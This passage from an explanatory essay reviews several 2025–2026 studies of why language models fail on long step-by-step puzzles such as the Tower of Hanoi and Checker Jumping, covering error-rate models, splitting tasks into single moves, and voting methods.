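The test's effective sample was also small. The Tower of Hanoi has one starting position for each number of disks, so at temperature zero a model should give nearly the same response every time, and repeated attempts amount to little more than one. R1 failed more than four in five of its ordinary eight-disk attempts, so one more failure is weak support for the researchers' further suggestion that sampling delays the collapse.

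### Why a constant error rate is too simple

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured how error rates change over a long task that is much simpler than the Tower of Hanoi. They gave models a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

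When the models answered without writing out their working, all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that either all of them were correct or a chosen share were wrong. Some models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone caused some of the decline. Planted errors lowered accuracy further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The largest models stayed accurate over long conversations when the earlier answers were correct, but not when many of them were wrong.

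Self-conditioning disappeared when the researchers tested Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on, so it is a doubtful explanation for the Apple results, which came from reasoning models. Earlier wrong moves also can't explain the first wrong move in a list, although a mistake in the model's working could have led to it.

Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single response. The researchers measured how many additions each model could do with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek's V3 could not do four without writing out its working, while DeepSeek's R1 did more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

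These figures can't be converted into a number of Tower of Hanoi disks, because a model can add numbers in any order or in separate groups, as the researchers acknowledge, whereas each Tower of Hanoi move depends on the earlier ones. But the results show that models can fail through length alone when they have the plan and every step is easy. Sinha and colleagues argue that such failures should not count as an inability to reason. They interpret Apple's results the same way, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong.

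The Tower of Hanoi experiment in *A model of errors in transformers* is closer to Apple's. Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind always used ten disks and varied only the number of opening moves they asked for, so the answer could grow longer while the puzzle stayed the same. They put the binary rule in the prompt. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list of moves wouldn't help.

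On move 6, for example, the second-smallest disk moves, because 6 is 110 in binary and its rightmost 1 is in the second place from the right. The prompt, which labels this disk 7 in the published example, also explains that it cycles from peg 0 to peg 1 to peg 2. The disk has moved once before, at move 2, so it is on peg 1, and move 6 takes it to peg 2. The model still has to keep track of where each disk is.

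The researchers tested R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally with 200 responses for each length. According to the curves they fitted to the collapse in accuracy, R1 gets 50% of answers correct at about 37 moves, Flash at about 69 and Pro at about 130.

R1 did worse with this rule than in Apple's ordinary test, where it sometimes produced a correct list of at least 255 moves. The unfamiliar labels may have made the puzzle harder, or R1 may have found the binary rule harder to apply than the recursive method it already knew. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it had no version with ordinary labels or without the rule.

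The simple formula p^M fitted the results poorly. This table compares it with the fitted curve for Flash, with both set to 50% at 69 moves.

| Moves requested | Constant error rate | Fitted curve for Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 70% | 98% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 138 | 25% | 9% |

If the error rate were constant, accuracy would start to fall from the first move. The fitted curve instead stays almost flat and then drops much faster. *A model of errors in transformers* explains this shape through attention, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Only a few earlier tokens matter for any move, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. As the text grows, these small errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold.

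The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which measures the noise, and q, roughly the number of different ways in which the model can go wrong. For a list of c moves, the accuracy is the probability that X < q/(rc²), where X is the sum of the squares of q independent random errors, each drawn from a standard bell curve. (A generalised form of the same formula allows q to be a fraction.)

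Apple's temperature-zero test is not evidence for or against this explanation. The errors build up in the calculation that produces the token probabilities, before temperature has any effect, so choosing tokens without randomness would not remove them.

A good fit doesn't prove the explanation is right. Raju and Netrapalli chose r and q separately for each model and task, which makes the curve very flexible. They assumed the small errors tend to push in the same direction, but a version with unrelated errors fitted about equally well. They preferred their version because its values of q were easier to interpret. They did not measure attention inside the models.

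The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fit once they made the model follow a single method. However, the fitted q was then about 0.6, which is hard to interpret as a number of ways to go wrong.

A change to the prompt provided better support. The researchers had Flash tag each digit in a multiplication with its place value, which should make it easier for the model to attend to the right digits. Flash was then more accurate than Pro with an ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also told Flash to check its conversions carefully, which could have improved its accuracy by itself.

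Raju and Netrapalli took the Tower of Hanoi fit as evidence that the collapse was not a failure of reasoning. The curve does not establish this, because it describes only how often the models failed at each length. A model that gradually lost track of the procedure might produce a similar curve.

### Asking for fewer moves at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) split the puzzle into short requests. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. Although no single answer was long, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

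This is good evidence that output limits were not the only problem. The researchers also blamed the structure of the puzzle, but splitting the moves across several responses doesn't reduce the number that have to be right. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of solving the eight-disk puzzle is 8% whether the 255 moves come in one response or in fifty.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether models can follow supplied steps. The researchers reused Apple's original prompts with minor changes and do not mention adding the algorithm. Without a rule for continuing from the middle of the puzzle, a model has to work out from the board which part of the recursive solution it has reached. In a second experiment, two copies of Gemini took turns proposing moves and began to struggle with only four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal,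 which looks more like losing track of the plan than making a mistake in carrying it out.

Gemini did far better on River Crossing, where it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes about 200 crossings but can repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs go over and one pair comes back. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. Long answers are therefore not always hard for a model, and difficulty depends on what it has to work out at each step.

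Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting to its limit by asking for one move per request. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, on a puzzle with 20 disks. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a two-part rule:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
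- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

The model replied with its move and the new position, which a program passed on to the next request. This rule solves any puzzle with an even number of disks, and the solver only has to remember the previous move. When the researchers gave models no method, this was the one they suggested most often.

The model's error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. But even one error in 1,000 moves would make success over 1,048,575 moves practically impossible, so they had the program collect answers for each move until one had three more votes than any other. The program threw out responses that were too long or badly formatted, including any whose new position had missing or duplicate disks.

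If the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, this kind of voting reduces the error rate to about one in a billion moves. The chance of getting every move right then rises to about 99.9%. In the full run, the system solved the puzzle without an error.

The errors weren't completely independent. One move needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Still, the run shows that a fairly weak model can apply a supplied rule reliably enough for voting to remove its mistakes. The program tracked the position and counted the votes, so the run doesn't show that the model could write a million moves by itself. Meyerson and colleagues also included the rule in every prompt, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the rule helped.

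In March 2026, Pushkin and Abbé gave models the best strategy for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, then compared asking for the whole solution in one response with asking for one move per request. Asking for single moves generally worked better. They also let models complete as many moves as they could before a restart, which worked better for GPT-5.2 on some of the larger puzzles.

In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8% of the time. In Checker Jumping, however, it made almost no errors on most moves but got a few moves wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more checkers a side. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 checkers a side. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the voting rule above picks the right one about 23%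 of the time.

Most of the Checker Jumping errors came after the model had chosen a correct move. When writing out the new board, o4-mini tended to drop a checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé suggested that numbering the checkers might prevent this, but did not test it. If they are right, part of what looks like a failure to follow steps is difficulty copying repeated symbols.

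They instead tried a method called LEAD, in which the model first gives several independent answers for the next move. If these disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and a vote among those predictions decides the move. A model that gets a hard move wrong when it starts at that move can sometimes get it right when it starts one move earlier. The table gives the share of Checker Jumping puzzles solved.

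| Model | Checkers a side | Moves needed | Single moves with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Using voting alone, GPT-5.2 did much better with 14 checkers a side than with 13. A few hard positions could produce that result, but a fixed error rate or a general limit on length would not. The gains from LEAD required many more tokens. With 17 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 used about 44 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with two million with voting alone.

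These puzzles are far larger than the one on which Apple's models collapsed, which had four checkers a side. Apple's prompt described a search, while Pushkin and Abbé supplied a better strategy, but they also used newer models and split up the task. They did not run the same tests without the strategy, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from it.

### Newer models

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these experiments, and Pushkin and Abbé ran it at a low reasoning setting. It is no longer current, so its results don't show how long a list of moves today's models could write in one response without tools. AI systems proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026, which is strong evidence against the broader claim that AI models cannot reason. However, a proof doesn't measure how reliably a model can write out hundreds of routine moves.
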